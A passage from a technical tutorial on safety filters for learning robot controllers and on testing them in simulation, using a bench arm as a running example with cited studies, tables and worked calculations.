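For the fixture, the best the arm can do is brake fully, so $V = d - 0.2 - v^2/10$. At 0.5 m and 1.0 m/s the value is 0.2 m, which means that the hand could still stop with 0.2 m to spare. Most problems have no such formula, and software calculates the value from

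$$V(s) = \min\Bigl\{\,h(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Bigr\}$$

where $s'$ is the state that instruction $a$ leads to. A state is only as safe as its present margin or the best next state, whichever is worse. The software starts with $V = h$, which ignores the future, and applies the equation to every state. After one pass the values account for one step ahead, after two passes for two steps, and so on until they stop changing.

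The filter then checks the value of the state that each proposed instruction would lead to. At 0.5 m and 0.4 m, it would let the bench hand continue at 1.0 m/s. At 0.3 m, the same instruction would take the hand to 0.2 m with no room to brake, so the filter brakes fully and the hand stops exactly at the limit.

The number of states grows rapidly with each added dimension. With 100 values each for distance and speed, the fixture problem has 10,000 states. A seven-joint arm, with seven angles and seven speeds, has 10²⁸ states at the same resolution. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact calculation doesn't scale beyond six dimensions. For larger problems, researchers train a neural network to estimate the value from simulated rollouts.

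Li built a safety filter for a Unitree G1 humanoid that uses features from the robot's camera and lidar instead of an exact state. The filter checks commands made up of three numbers (forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate), which a separate walking controller turns into joint movements. If one network gives a proposed command too low a value, a second network supplies a safer command. During training, coming within 1.0 m of an obstacle counted as a failure.

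Li tested the filter on the real robot in ten set-ups, each with a bin directly in the robot's path. Between the two rounds of tests, the networks trained further on 157 recordings of the real robot under remote control.

| Sensors | Collisions in 10 set-ups, trained only in simulation | Collisions after training on real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | 10 |
| Camera | 8 | 5 |
| Lidar | 3 | 1 |
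| Both | 2 | 1 |

Ten set-ups are too few to show whether using both sensors is better than using lidar alone, but the camera-only filter was clearly worse. Even with both sensors and the extra training, the robot came within 0.68 m of the obstacle on average, well inside the 1.0 m boundary. A learned filter of this kind reduces collisions, but it doesn't guarantee that a robot that starts in the safe set will stay there.

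### Switching to a fallback controller

The third design needs neither a barrier function nor a value for every state. Engineers write a simple fallback controller and name a condition in which the robot can safely remain. For the bench arm, the fallback is full braking and the safe condition is standing still. For each proposed instruction, the filter does the following:

1. It predicts the state the robot would be in after carrying out the instruction.
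2. It simulates the fallback controller from that state.
3. If the simulated robot reaches the safe condition without breaking a limit, the instruction goes to the motors.
4. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over at once.

The filter can safely take over because it already simulated the fallback from the robot's current state when it approved the previous instruction. At the fixture, this filter makes the same decisions as reachability analysis because its fallback is full braking, and nothing stops the hand sooner. If the fallback braked at only 2.5 m/s², the filter would have to intervene 0.1 m earlier.

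A related design, the model predictive safety filter, searches for a sequence of instructions that ends in a safe condition, rather than relying on a fallback fixed in advance. It changes the controller's proposal as little as possible. Some filters also simulate several possible futures for each instruction, a method that belongs with the topic of running the simulated copy while the robot works.

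| Design | What engineers must supply | Calculation for each instruction | Result at 0.5 m when the controller asks for 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | A valid $h$ and a model of the motion | A small optimisation | Slows the hand to 0.6 m/s |
| Reachability | A value function, calculated or learned in advance | A lookup or a pass through a network | Passes 1.0 m/s |
| Fallback switching | A fallback controller, a safe end condition and a simulator | A short simulation | Passes 1.0 m/s |

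### Does the filter hold back learning?

Oh and colleagues prove that the best controller with a perfect filter scores the same as the best controller that never breaks a limit, so filtering need not make a robot slower or clumsier than safety requires. They treat the filter as part of the robot. A perfect filter leaves every safe controller unchanged, so the learner can still find the best safe one. The motors receive only safe instructions, whatever the learner proposes, so no filtered controller can score higher than the best safe one.

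The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, every training run starts inside the safe set, rewards are bounded, and neither the machine nor the reward changes over time. It covers only the end result of learning, not how long learning takes or whether a particular algorithm reaches that result.

Two of these assumptions don't fit the bench well. One is that the machine doesn't change, since wear and changing conditions are the main reason to keep learning. The other is that the filter is perfect, when the rule $v \le 2h$ is stricter than necessary and slows the arm. Under that rule, the hand needs about 0.9 s to move from 0.5 m to 0.25 m from the fixture, compared with 0.35 s when it runs at full speed and brakes at the last moment. If the arm places a part every 5 s, the difference is about a tenth of the cycle. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 would cut the 0.9 s to less than 0.4 s, but would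 also use all of the arm's braking power.

Oh and colleagues trained a simulated two-wheeled car to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle inside walls. They ran each training method five times per task. With a fallback filter, the car never broke a limit during training, and its final score was at least as high as without the filter. It also learned faster on the circle task, probably because the filter kept it from wasting attempts on driving into the wall.

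*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested a model predictive safety filter on a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor drone. A controller trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was switched on, because it kept proposing moves that the filter changed.

They tried three changes to training, separately and together. The filter corrects every action during training, so the learner experiences the drone as it will behave in use. The learner also loses reward for each correction:

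$$r' = r - \beta\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{sent}} \rVert^2$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. At the bench, cutting 1.0 m/s to 0.6 would cost $0.16\beta$ and cutting it to 0.4 would cost $0.36\beta$, so larger corrections hurt disproportionately. Finally, each training run starts only from a state where the filter can find a safe plan. The researchers found that these changes removed violations during training, made learning more efficient and gave smoother, more accurate flight with the filter on.

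They also warn that a controller trained this way may come to depend on the filter and fly badly without it. This doesn't matter if the filter always stays on.

### Should the filter stay on after training?

Yang and colleagues think the filter can be removed after training. They train the controller with a barrier filter and a penalty for proposing unsafe actions, so that it learns to avoid them by itself, and then deploy it without the filter. They do this because a humanoid's onboard computer has little time for extra computation, and because noisy estimates of the robot's position make an explicit filter unreliable. On a real Unitree G1, a controller trained this way steered around obstacles even when the operator directed it straight at them, and climbed stairs with 0.3 m steps.

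In their own simulation, removing the filter worsened the results. A simple robot had to reach a goal in 1,000 random layouts without hitting obstacles or walls.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

Removing the filter raised the best controller's failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. The controller trained with only the filter did worse without it than one that had never had a filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn about this dependence. With the filter off, training with both the filter and the penalty worked barely better than training with the penalty alone. The gap was wider (91.7% against 87.6%) when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion.

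Oh and colleagues take the opposite position. Their guarantee covers the controller together with the filter it trained with, so the same filter has to run in use. The H1 humanoid is also evidence against relying on training alone, since its controller was trained to respect the robot's limits but still broke them 10 times a second. The argument about computing time looks weaker too, because the complete filter of Muraccioli and colleagues took about 0.35 ms per cycle for 19 joints on a laptop-class processor, less than 15% of the time available.

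Yang and colleagues' argument about noise is stronger, because a filter with a wrong position estimate can make a wrong correction. But the controller has to act on the same noisy sensors, and removing the filter doesn't reduce their noise. Continued learning is another reason to leave the filter on, since a separate filter stays the same when an update changes the controller. At the bench, the filter should stay on, and the penalty is still useful because it reduces how often the filter must act.

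### Building a set of instructions that are all safe

Another approach is to stop the controller from proposing anything unsafe. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), written by members of the team that developed ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold), explains how the method does this. A point on a sphere stays on the surface if it moves only along it. ATACOM treats the robot's limits as such a surface and gives the controller only the directions that run along it.

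At the bench, a requirement to keep the hand exactly 0.2 m above the table would define a surface directly, but a minimum of 0.2 m allows the hand to be anywhere above that surface. ATACOM adds a variable for the distance beyond 0.2 m, which turns the minimum into an equation. The learner can then try random actions without needing a filter to correct them.

In simulated air hockey, a Kuka arm learned to play while keeping its tool on the table's surface and away from the edges. It still violated these limits slightly, because a digital controller holds each action for a moment and the arm drifts off the surface, as a car does if it drives straight on a bend. A correction term pulls the arm back, and a faster control loop makes the violations smaller.

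The method needs limits that depend on things the robot controls, such as its own joints. The developers extended it to other moving objects, but the extended version guarantees safety only one step at a time. In their example, a prey animal avoids each predator at every moment and still ends up surrounded. A filter based on a true safe set would rule out the moves that lead to being surrounded, but only if its model included how the predators might behave.

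### When the robot differs from the model

All of these methods predict what an instruction will do, and the prediction can be wrong. Muraccioli and colleagues found that the mass in their humanoid's official model was off by more than 8 kg, over 10% of the real robot's mass. They corrected the model as well as they could and added an observer, software that estimates unexplained forces by comparing predicted with measured motion. Their analysis shows that the robot can still stray slightly outside the safe set because of the remaining error. With the bench settings used earlier, an unexplained acceleration of 0.5 m/s² could take the hand about 3 cm past the limit (0.5 ÷ 16).

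A wrong model matters more the later the filter acts. Suppose a heavy part raises the arm's effective mass from 9 to 12 kg. The same braking force of 45 N can then slow the arm at only 3.75 m/s². A fallback filter that still assumes 5 m/s² would start braking at 0.3 m, and the hand would stop 3 cm too close to the fixture. The barrier rule $v \le 2h$ slows the hand earlier and needs only 2 m/s², so it would still work in this case.

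Motor limits cause similar problems. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested simple barrier rules that ignored how fast the robot could accelerate. In a one-dimensional task where the reward lay outside the safe region, a cautious setting kept 99.95% of runs safe but gave up some reward. A less cautious setting kept none of them safe, because the rule allowed speeds too high for the robot to brake in time.

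The order of the checks matters for the same reason. An acceleration limit applied after the filter can override it, raising a requested speed of 0.4 m/s to 0.5 m/s. The filter has to account for the motor limits when it chooses an instruction, as the H1's filter does with torque.

### When no allowed instruction is left

The filter's optimisation problem has no solution when several limits conflict or a push takes the robot out of the safe set. On simulated rough ground, this happened to the H1 about 5% of the time with one version of Muraccioli and colleagues' filter and 11% with the other. Muraccioli and colleagues tried two responses: letting the joints resist motion passively, or going back to the controller's own torques within the motor limits. The robot stayed up for a median of 10 to 11 s in either case, but neither response comes with a safety guarantee.

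The person at the bench is a more basic example. Someone can approach at 1.6 m/s but the arm retreats at 1.0 m/s, so no instruction can keep them 0.8 m apart forever. Speed and separation monitoring therefore requires only that the arm has stopped by the time the person can reach it.

Zhang and colleagues designed their learned filter for cases where some harm is unavoidable. A network predicts how far any part of the robot will enter a protected area after each possible instruction. If some instructions lead to no intrusion, the filter is trained to send the one closest to the proposed instruction. If every instruction leads to an intrusion, it favours the one with the smallest.

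They tested it on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, next to an area that represented a person. With the filter, the walking robot kept 97% of its reward and stayed out of the area in 99.95% of 4,096 runs, compared with 80.4% without a filter. When something pushed the robot at the start, it stayed out in 85.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% without a filter. A simple barrier filter kept it out in 84.5%, and the one-point difference could be due to chance.

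In the runs where the robot was pushed and every method failed, it went an average of about 0.15 m into the area with the learned filter, about 0.17 m with the simple barriers, and 0.25 m with no filter. The robot had learned to give up its balance and fall away from the person, which the researchers counted as safe. They didn't measure how hard the robot would hit someone. The trials on a real humanoid were demonstrations without statistics.

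### Jitter and errors in learned values

A controller that doesn't account for its filter may keep commanding a move that the filter blocks. The filter brakes, the robot returns to a state where the move is allowed, the controller speeds up again, and the filter brakes again. Engineers call this chattering. It wears out the machine and makes its motion harder for people to predict. Filters that switch abruptly to a fallback are prone to it, while a barrier rule like $v \le 2h$ slows the hand smoothly. Training with the filter on also helps, because the controller learns to avoid commanding moves that the filter would block. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure chattering by how much the instructions change from one step to the next, which would also be easy to calculate from the bench arm's command log.

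A filter that relies on a network's learned value function can pass a bad instruction without any warning. In the car experiments by Oh and colleagues, such a filter allowed some violations, although fewer than unfiltered training. Another filter used the same learned fallback but simulated it to check whether the car would come to a stop, and it allowed no violations. Because of this check, a mistake in the network could make the filter too cautious but not unsafe, provided that the simulator was right.

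The network's training data also has to include enough dangerous states. When Zhang and colleagues left out rollouts in which a backup controller tried to avoid harm, the share of safe runs in their one-dimensional test fell from 100% to an average of 84%. This is a particular worry with online learning, because a controller that earns more reward by moving faster may drift towards states where the network overestimates the safety margin and the filter doesn't slow it down. An engineer can require the estimated margin to exceed a fixed value above zero before the filter passes an instruction, but this protects only against errors smaller than that value.

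### Hazards outside the filter's limits

A filter enforces only the limits its designers gave it. At the bench, $h$ measures the distance between the hand and the fixture, and doesn't account for the elbow or a part held in the gripper. A 15 cm part sticking out of the gripper could therefore come within 5 cm of the fixture without violating the filter's limit.

The same thing happened on a larger scale when Muraccioli and colleagues commanded the H1 humanoid to walk fast in simulation. Their filter removed every violation of the joint and collision limits, but every filtered run ended in a fall. The median time to a fall was about 3 s, compared with 2.6 s for the unfiltered runs, which ended at a violation. None of the limits covered balance. Protecting the joints is useful, but the fall is a greater concern for a person standing next to the robot.

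### What a machine-checked proof covers

Even with the right limits, the filter's software can contain mistakes, and one remedy is to prove that it doesn't. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, wrote a safety monitor in Lean, a language for both writing programs and checking mathematical proofs about them. The proofs apply to the program itself, so there is no separate implementation to check against the proven version.

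The monitor reads the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force and an emergency signal. It classifies the situation as safe, warning, danger or emergency, and responds by continuing, slowing down, making a protective stop or making an emergency stop. Lean checked three main results, which hold for every possible combination of readings and thresholds:

- The monitor never chooses a response that its policy forbids for the current level of risk.
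- It lets the robot continue unrestricted only if it has classified the situation as safe.
- It always chooses the mildest response that the policy permits.

Testing couldn't establish any of these for all possible readings. Rashid also ran the monitor on seven example situations, and it responded as intended in each.

The proofs take the sensor readings and thresholds as given. If a frozen sensor reports that the person is 2 m away, the monitor will let the arm continue, as its rules require, even if the person has moved closer. If someone types 0.08 m as the stopping distance instead of 0.80 m, all three results still hold. Rashid leaves the choice of thresholds to whoever installs the system and hasn't yet connected the monitor to a physical robot or to live sensors.

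The monitor also evaluates each moment separately and contains no model of how the arm moves. Lean has therefore checked that the monitor commands a lower speed when there is a warning, but not that an arm at that speed can stop before it reaches the person. Proving that the arm can stop in time would require the braking distance, the delays and the person's speed, which are the quantities that define a safe set.

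## Testing the controller in simulation before the robot moves

Rollouts in a simulated copy of the robot can test whether the arm stops in time, because the copy runs the sensors, controller, filter, motors and brakes together. A proof about a safety monitor does not establish this.

### Three ways to build the copy

Most copies run on a physics engine, a program that stores the mass, position and speed of every object and calculates how forces change them over one short time step after another. For an object of mass $m$ under a force $F$, a simple version of the step is

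$$v_{k+1} = v_k + \frac{F}{m}\,\Delta t, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + v_{k+1}\,\Delta t$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. Suppose the bench arm, with its effective mass of 9 kg, brakes from 1.0 m/s with a force of 45 N. A step of 0.01 s cuts the speed to 0.95 m/s and moves the hand 9.5 mm. After 20 steps the hand has stopped, 95 mm from where it began to brake. The exact answer is 100 mm, so the copy is 5 mm too optimistic. With steps of 0.001 s the error is only 0.5 mm.

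Contact is harder to calculate, because the engine has to find forces that keep objects from passing through each other while friction stays within its limit. Engines make different compromises between speed and accuracy here. Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, chose one that calculates forces precisely at joints, motors and contacts, which matters when a safety limit is a force. (Three of the four work for the company that makes it.)

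A physics engine needs a model of every object, and engineers can save some of the work of making these models by reconstructing the scene from photographs. In Gaussian splatting, software represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered views match the photographs. The images look realistic, but the blobs have no mass or friction. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) therefore combines a phone scan of the workspace with a separate model of how soft objects move. *Reconstruction by Generation* (2026) describes methods that correct reconstructed shapes to make them physically plausible. Without such corrections, a scanned part might overlap the bench by 2 mm, for example, and the engine may push it out so hard that it jumps.

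A learned video model predicts camera images without using explicit physics. *BWM* (2026) takes the first camera image, the most recent images and the next few hand-position instructions, and predicts the images that should follow. It then uses its predictions as the recent images for the next round, so errors can build up. Engineers don't have to model each object, but they do need recordings of a robot acting in similar scenes. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that a plausible video doesn't show that a model has captured the effects of the robot's actions.

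| Kind of copy | What engineers supply | What it predicts | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | Shapes, masses, friction, motor models | Motion and force | Wrong contact forces, images that look too clean |
| Scene from photographs | Photographs, plus a physics model | Realistic images, with motion from the physics model | Shapes that look right but behave wrongly |
| Learned video model | Recorded images and instructions | Future camera images | Motion that looks right but doesn't follow the instruction |

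The bench simulation has to rely mainly on the physics engine, because an image can't show whether the gripper is pressing on a finger with 100 N or 200 N, and only 100 N is within the limit. Photographs of the real bench could make the simulated camera images more realistic.

A good score in one simulator may not carry over to another. In *ROBOGATE*, a paper on a testing system from the company AgentAI, Kim (2026) trained a large robot model that succeeded in 97.65% of tasks in one simulator but in none of 68 industrial scenarios in another. Kim attributes the drop to the change of simulator, but the tasks also seem to have changed. Six other models scored zero on the 68 scenarios, while a hand-written controller completed them all, so the failures could instead come from a mismatch in how the models' instructions reached the arm.

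### Fitting the copy to the robot

System identification means adjusting the simulated robot's parameters until it moves like the real one. Engineers first have to make sure that the same software turns instructions into torques in simulation and on the real robot. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* reports small but important differences caused by a simulator's default setting, which did part of this calculation at each link's centre of mass.

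The bench arm gives a simple example. Engineers make the hand accelerate at four different rates and record the force each takes:

| Acceleration | Recorded force |
|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 19.5 N |
| 2 m/s² | 27.5 N |
| 3 m/s² | 36.5 N |
| 4 m/s² | 46.5 N |

The force is assumed to accelerate the mass and overcome a constant friction, so $F = ma + f$. The values of $m$ and $f$ that minimize the sum of the squared errors are a mass of 9 kg and a friction of 10 N, found by least squares. They predict every recorded force to within 0.5 N.

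If the engineers had left friction out, the best fit would have been a mass of 12.3 kg, more than a third too high. If they had recorded only the movement at 2 m/s², they couldn't have separated mass from friction, since 9 kg with 9.5 N of friction fits as well as 13 kg with 1.5 N. Recordings should therefore cover a wide range of speeds and accelerations. Engineers often use a chirp, a back-and-forth movement that gets steadily faster.

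Even varied recordings can't separate some quantities. If the software also fitted motor strength, doubling strength, mass and friction together would leave the predicted motion unchanged. *X2Real* (2026) recommends fitting in stages and not adjusting such quantities at the same time.

The delay needs to be fitted separately. If the real hand's position, as the controller receives it, trails the simulated hand's by 50 mm at 0.5 m/s and by 100 mm at 1.0 m/s, the simulation is missing a delay of 0.1 s. A wrong zero position would give the same gap at both speeds.

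For a whole arm, software replays recorded instructions in the copy and compares the joint angles. *REALM* (2025) fits 14 parameters in this way, two for each of seven joints, by minimising

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\bigl\lVert q^{\text{real}}_{i,t}-q^{\text{sim}}_{i,t}\bigr\rVert^2$$

where $q$ is the set of joint angles, $i$ counts the recorded movements and $t$ the moments within each. The two parameters are the joint's friction and its armature, which is the motor's own resistance to changes of speed.

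The most detailed recent case is a robot hand with 16 joints that moves objects between its fingers. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) mounted one of the hand's motors on a test stand and recorded 240 swings of a pendulum with different weights, arm lengths and motor settings. They fitted a motor model that includes several kinds of friction and used it for all 16 joints. Then they sent a 30-second chirp, a signal that sweeps through a range of frequencies, to both the real hand and the simulated one. The joint readings lagged the instructions by 17.5 ms, and the depth images lagged by 75 ms. Adding these delays to the model reduced the root-mean-square difference between the simulated and real joint angles from 1.14° to 0.45°. At the end of a 0.8 m arm, those errors would displace the hand by about 16 mm and 6 mm,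 respectively.

A model with many parameters can fit the noise in the recordings, so a close fit doesn't prove that the parameters are right. A better test is whether the model can predict movements that weren't used in the fit. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) ran this test on a model of a Booster K1 humanoid with 60 fitted parameters. It compared three fitting methods, and the models fitted by all three predicted new movements better than the original model. It left the body's mass and center of mass out of the fit because the robot's own sensors couldn't track the body accurately enough.

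Fitted values can also compensate for the simulator's own errors. In *Tune to Learn*, the real motor loop ran 1,000 times a second but the simulated physics ran only 100 times, and the paper includes this difference among the errors that fitting had to reduce. The friction fitted in such a simulation partly corrects for coarse time steps, so engineers who change the time step or the physics engine should fit it again.

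### Testing over a range of values

Some values change from one job to the next, and even a good fit leaves some uncertainty. Domain randomisation handles both by drawing new values for each rollout from a chosen range. Chuang and colleagues centred few of their ranges on a measurement and made most of them wide:

| Quantity | Measured or standard value | Range in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Age of joint readings | 4.9 ms | 0–50 ms |
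| Delay before the motors respond | 12.6 ms | 0–33 ms |
| Delay of depth images | 62.4 ms | 0–100 ms |
| Motor strength | Fitted value | 10% either way |
| Mass of a rubber duck | 46.7 g | 20–70 g |

*AdaDexTrack* (2026) varies the objects more than the arm. That makes sense for the bench too, because the arm stays the same while the parts in its gripper change.

Engineers use domain randomisation in training to keep the controller from relying on one exact value, and in testing to find where the controller stops working. The test range should therefore extend somewhat beyond the training range. Engineers should also look at the results for each section of the range, because an average can hide a high violation rate in one section. If 1% of rollouts break a limit and all of those involve the heaviest 5% of parts, the violation rate for those parts is 20%.

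### Noise, limits and the filter belong in the copy

A simulation test can be worthless if it leaves out the faults of real sensors. In one condition of *ACE-CaP-0*, a 2026 study of robot programs written by an AI coding agent, the agent worked only in simulation to refine a program for plugging in a charger. The program then failed all 30 trials on the robot, each time before grasping the plug. The simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulated depth camera lacked the real camera's blind region at close range. When the agent could switch between simulation and the robot during development, the final program succeeded in all 30 trials.

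The study developed only one program under each condition, and the conditions differed in other ways. The agent that worked only in simulation received all its demonstrations at the start. Receiving them this way also hurt performance when the agent worked on the real robot without simulation (16 successes out of 30), but this alone probably wouldn't make every grasp fail.

In simulation, Chuang and colleagues dropped 3% of instructions at random and kept the motors on the old target for up to 0.2 s afterwards. They also added noise, missing pixels and false thin objects to the simulated depth images, but the controller that relied on the depth camera still did much worse with a real knife and wineglass than with simulated ones, possibly because its position estimates for those objects sometimes had much larger errors than in simulation.

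The simulated copy also needs the same limits on instructions as the real robot. Without the bench arm's acceleration limit, a simulated hand would reach a part that the real hand misses by 10 cm, as in the earlier example of trimmed instructions. The copy should run the actual limiting software instead of a simplified version.

The simulated copy must also include the safety filter, with the settings it will have on the robot, because the filter changes which states the controller reaches. Simulation is also a convenient place to tune the filter. Chuang and colleagues trained a filter that corrects a robot hand's movements to keep it from dropping things, and compared five settings in simulation. On the real hand, the setting they chose cut drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 attempts, and the share of target positions reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. Tests with the filter off are useful too, because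 a controller that constantly proposes unsafe movements can still pass with the filter on.

### Writing the test plan

A test plan starts with normal work and then adds cases at the edge of what the design allows, followed by faults. For the bench, it could include these:

| Kind of case | What happens in the rollout | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The person collects finished parts while the arm works | No limit broken, part placed |
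| Boundary | The person walks in at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves at 1.0 m/s | Arm at rest before the person can reach it |
| Boundary | The same, with the heaviest part in the gripper | The same |
| Fault | The camera repeats one image for 0.4 s | Hand stays 0.2 m from the closing clamps |
| Fault | The controller sends nothing for 0.15 s | Arm brakes |
| Fault | The gripper reads "closed" but holds nothing | Arm stops and reports an empty grip |

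The case with the heaviest part exposes a real problem. With the 12 kg effective mass from the filter example, the arm brakes at only 3.75 m/s² and needs 0.27 s to stop. The separation formula then gives

$$1.6 \times 0.367 + 0.10 + 0.13 + 0.12 \approx 0.94\ \text{m}$$

and the scanner's 0.80 m is too short. Engineers would have to slow the arm when it carries such a part, limit the weight, or move the scanner's boundary. The copy can reveal this only if its brakes have a fixed force. If somebody has typed in a fixed deceleration of 5 m/s², the test passes.

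Tests should also combine faults. Liu and Thapa Magar's simulated robot coped fairly well with a delay, but much worse when the camera was also turned. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) provides a set of simulated execution errors for such tests and cautions that a higher task success rate under these errors does not guarantee safety.

A team has to write down the pass mark before the first rollout. If the pass mark is no violations in 300 rollouts, a controller that breaks a limit in 1% of rollouts will still pass about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300}$). If the team tests 20 such controllers, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. Rerunning a failed test with new random numbers until it passes causes the same problem.

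Kim's system has five requirements, and a controller must meet all of them:

- at least 92% of grasps succeed
- the average cycle takes no more than 1.1 times as long as a reference controller's
- the arm never collides with anything it isn't handling
- the arm drops at most 3% of parts
- the gripper misses the part no more than 1.2 times as often as the reference controller's

Requiring all five is better than requiring a good average, because speed could make up for a collision in an average. But "no collisions" means little without a required number of rollouts.

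The plan should also specify which rollouts to exclude from the results. In trials on the real hand, Chuang and colleagues repeated an attempt if the hand lost its connection, and excluded the interrupted one. That was reasonable for measuring skill, but at the bench a lost connection could itself be the hazard, so the results should include it.

### Searching for failures

Random rollouts rarely hit the worst combination of conditions. A failure search uses the results so far to choose what to try next. At the bench, it could work like this:

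1. Run a few hundred rollouts spread over all the conditions, such as the mass of the part and the moment the person walks in.
2. For each, record the smallest margin, for example how much room was left when the arm stopped.
3. Make small changes to the conditions with the smallest margins and run those.
4. Repeat until a limit breaks or the budget runs out.

The margin makes the search efficient. If each rollout returned only "safe" or "unsafe", the search would have no guidance until it found its first failure.

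To find the boundary between success and failure, Kim's search first spreads rollouts evenly over eight conditions, including friction, mass and the number of obstacles, then concentrates them where the controller succeeds 30% to 70% of the time. Running 30,000 rollouts took less than 14 hours on one computer. For a Franka arm with a hand-written controller, a formula fitted to the results gives the friction coefficient at which the arm succeeds half the time. This is about 0.56 at a mass of 0.5 kg and about 0.82 at 1 kg. The statistical model behind the formula is rough. Given one successful and one failed rollout, it assigns the failed one a higher risk only 78% of the time.

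*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for failures by making small, realistic changes to an object's shape until a controller that handled the original fails more than half the time. *StressDream* (2026) steers a video model towards pessimistic predictions for a given series of instructions. It sometimes predicts failure for recorded runs that succeeded, but argues that these aren't necessarily false alarms, since a risky run can succeed by luck. This is reasonable, but checking it would mean repeating the same run many times on a robot.

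The failure rate in a search doesn't estimate how often the robot will fail in everyday use. Kim's Franka controller failed in 66.7% of the evenly spread rollouts and 36.1% of the concentrated ones, though only the choice of conditions had changed. The evenly spread rollouts don't give an everyday rate either, because no factory handles slippery and rough parts in those proportions.

Suppose the bench arm stops too late only when it carries a heavy part and the person walks in during one particular 0.1 s of the 5 s cycle. A search finds these conditions, runs 100 rollouts there, and 60 of them fail. If one part in 100 is heavy and people arrive at random moments, the everyday rate is

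$$0.6 \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{0.1}{5} = 0.00012$$

or about one failure in 8,300 approaches. This conversion works only if engineers know how often each condition occurs. The failure still needs fixing, and the search found it with far fewer rollouts than random testing would need. A search that finds nothing, on the other hand, may simply have looked in the wrong place.

### Recalculating only the riskiest moments

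If several properties of an object are uncertain, simulating a full run for every combination of values takes too long. Johansson and colleagues instead simulate one full run with the most likely values, then recalculate only its most dangerous moments with other values.

They find those moments using the factor of safety, an engineering measure that divides what a component can withstand by the load on it. They invert the ratio, so 0 is safe and 1 is the point of failure. Suppose the bench gripper squeezes a 1 kg part with 20 N from each side and the friction coefficient is 0.5. Friction can then hold up to 20 N. Holding the part still takes 9.8 N, for a score of 0.49. Lifting it at 5 m/s² takes 14.8 N, for a score of 0.74. If the coefficient is really 0.3, friction can hold only 12 N and the part slips during the lift.

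In their simulation, one arm picked up a box and handed it to another. The most likely mass was 0.25 kg and the most likely friction coefficient was 0.5, but both were very uncertain. In the complete run, the box was closest to slipping while the first arm lifted it, and the motors worked hardest when the second arm stopped the box from sinking after the handover. For each of these two moments, the researchers recalculated a single time step for every combination in a 48 × 48 grid of mass and friction values. This took 4,608 steps, compared with 2.3 million for 2,304 full runs if each had 1,000 steps. They then averaged the scores, giving likely combinations more weight, and set the limit at 0.75.

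| Moment | Score at first | Score with better knowledge of the box |
|---|---|---|
| First arm lifts the box | 0.733 | 0.319 |
| Second arm stops the box from sinking | 0.781 | 0.367 |

The second moment exceeded the limit, so the plan failed the check. The researchers used no real robot. To imitate what would happen if the robot first tested the box, for instance by lifting it slightly, they narrowed the ranges by hand to values around 0.2 kg and 0.8. They then simulated a new complete run, and both scores were well within the limit.

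An average is a weak safety criterion. If the box has a 40% chance of slipping (a score of 1) and otherwise scores 0.55, the average is 0.73 and the plan passes. A limit on the probability of slipping would be easier to defend. The shortcut also assumes that the robot reaches each dangerous moment in roughly the same state whatever the box weighs. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that this fails if the true values are far from the likely ones. For example, a box that slips early never gets to the handover. They suggest more complete runs with different starting values, which would use up some of the time saved.

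### What a run without violations proves

If a controller's true violation rate is $p$, the probability of no violations in $n$ independent rollouts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Rollouts without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
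| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the violation rate were above 1%, 300 rollouts would produce at least one violation at least 95% of the time. Completing 300 rollouts without a violation therefore puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate at about 1%, though the rate may not be zero. A single violation in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the team would need about 470 rollouts in total, with no further violations, to bring it back to 1%.

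The same reasoning works for hours. With $\lambda$ failures per hour, the chance of no failures in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so the bound on $\lambda$ is about $3/T$. Performance level d requires the bench's protection to have fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing this by testing would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years on one robot.

A simulator could cover three million hours in 300 hours, or less than two weeks, by running a thousand copies at ten times real speed. But this would only bound the failure rate in the simulator. If every simulated arm brakes at 5 m/s² and the real arm manages only 3.75 m/s², every rollout contains the same mistake, and running more of them doesn't reveal it. Similarly, if the simulated scanner never misses anyone, engineers can't use it to estimate how often the real one does. More rollouts reduce the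 uncertainty due to chance but don't reduce the reality gap, which engineers can measure only with trials on the robot.

The bound also depends on the rollouts being independent and on the mix of conditions they came from. If a team runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and the simulator gives the same result each time a scenario is repeated, the team has only 30 independent rollouts and a bound of 9.5%. Rollouts from a failure search don't count towards the bound, because the search didn't draw them from everyday conditions. The bound holds for one version of the controller, so any update to the parameters restarts the count.

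### An early digital twin of a shared welding cell

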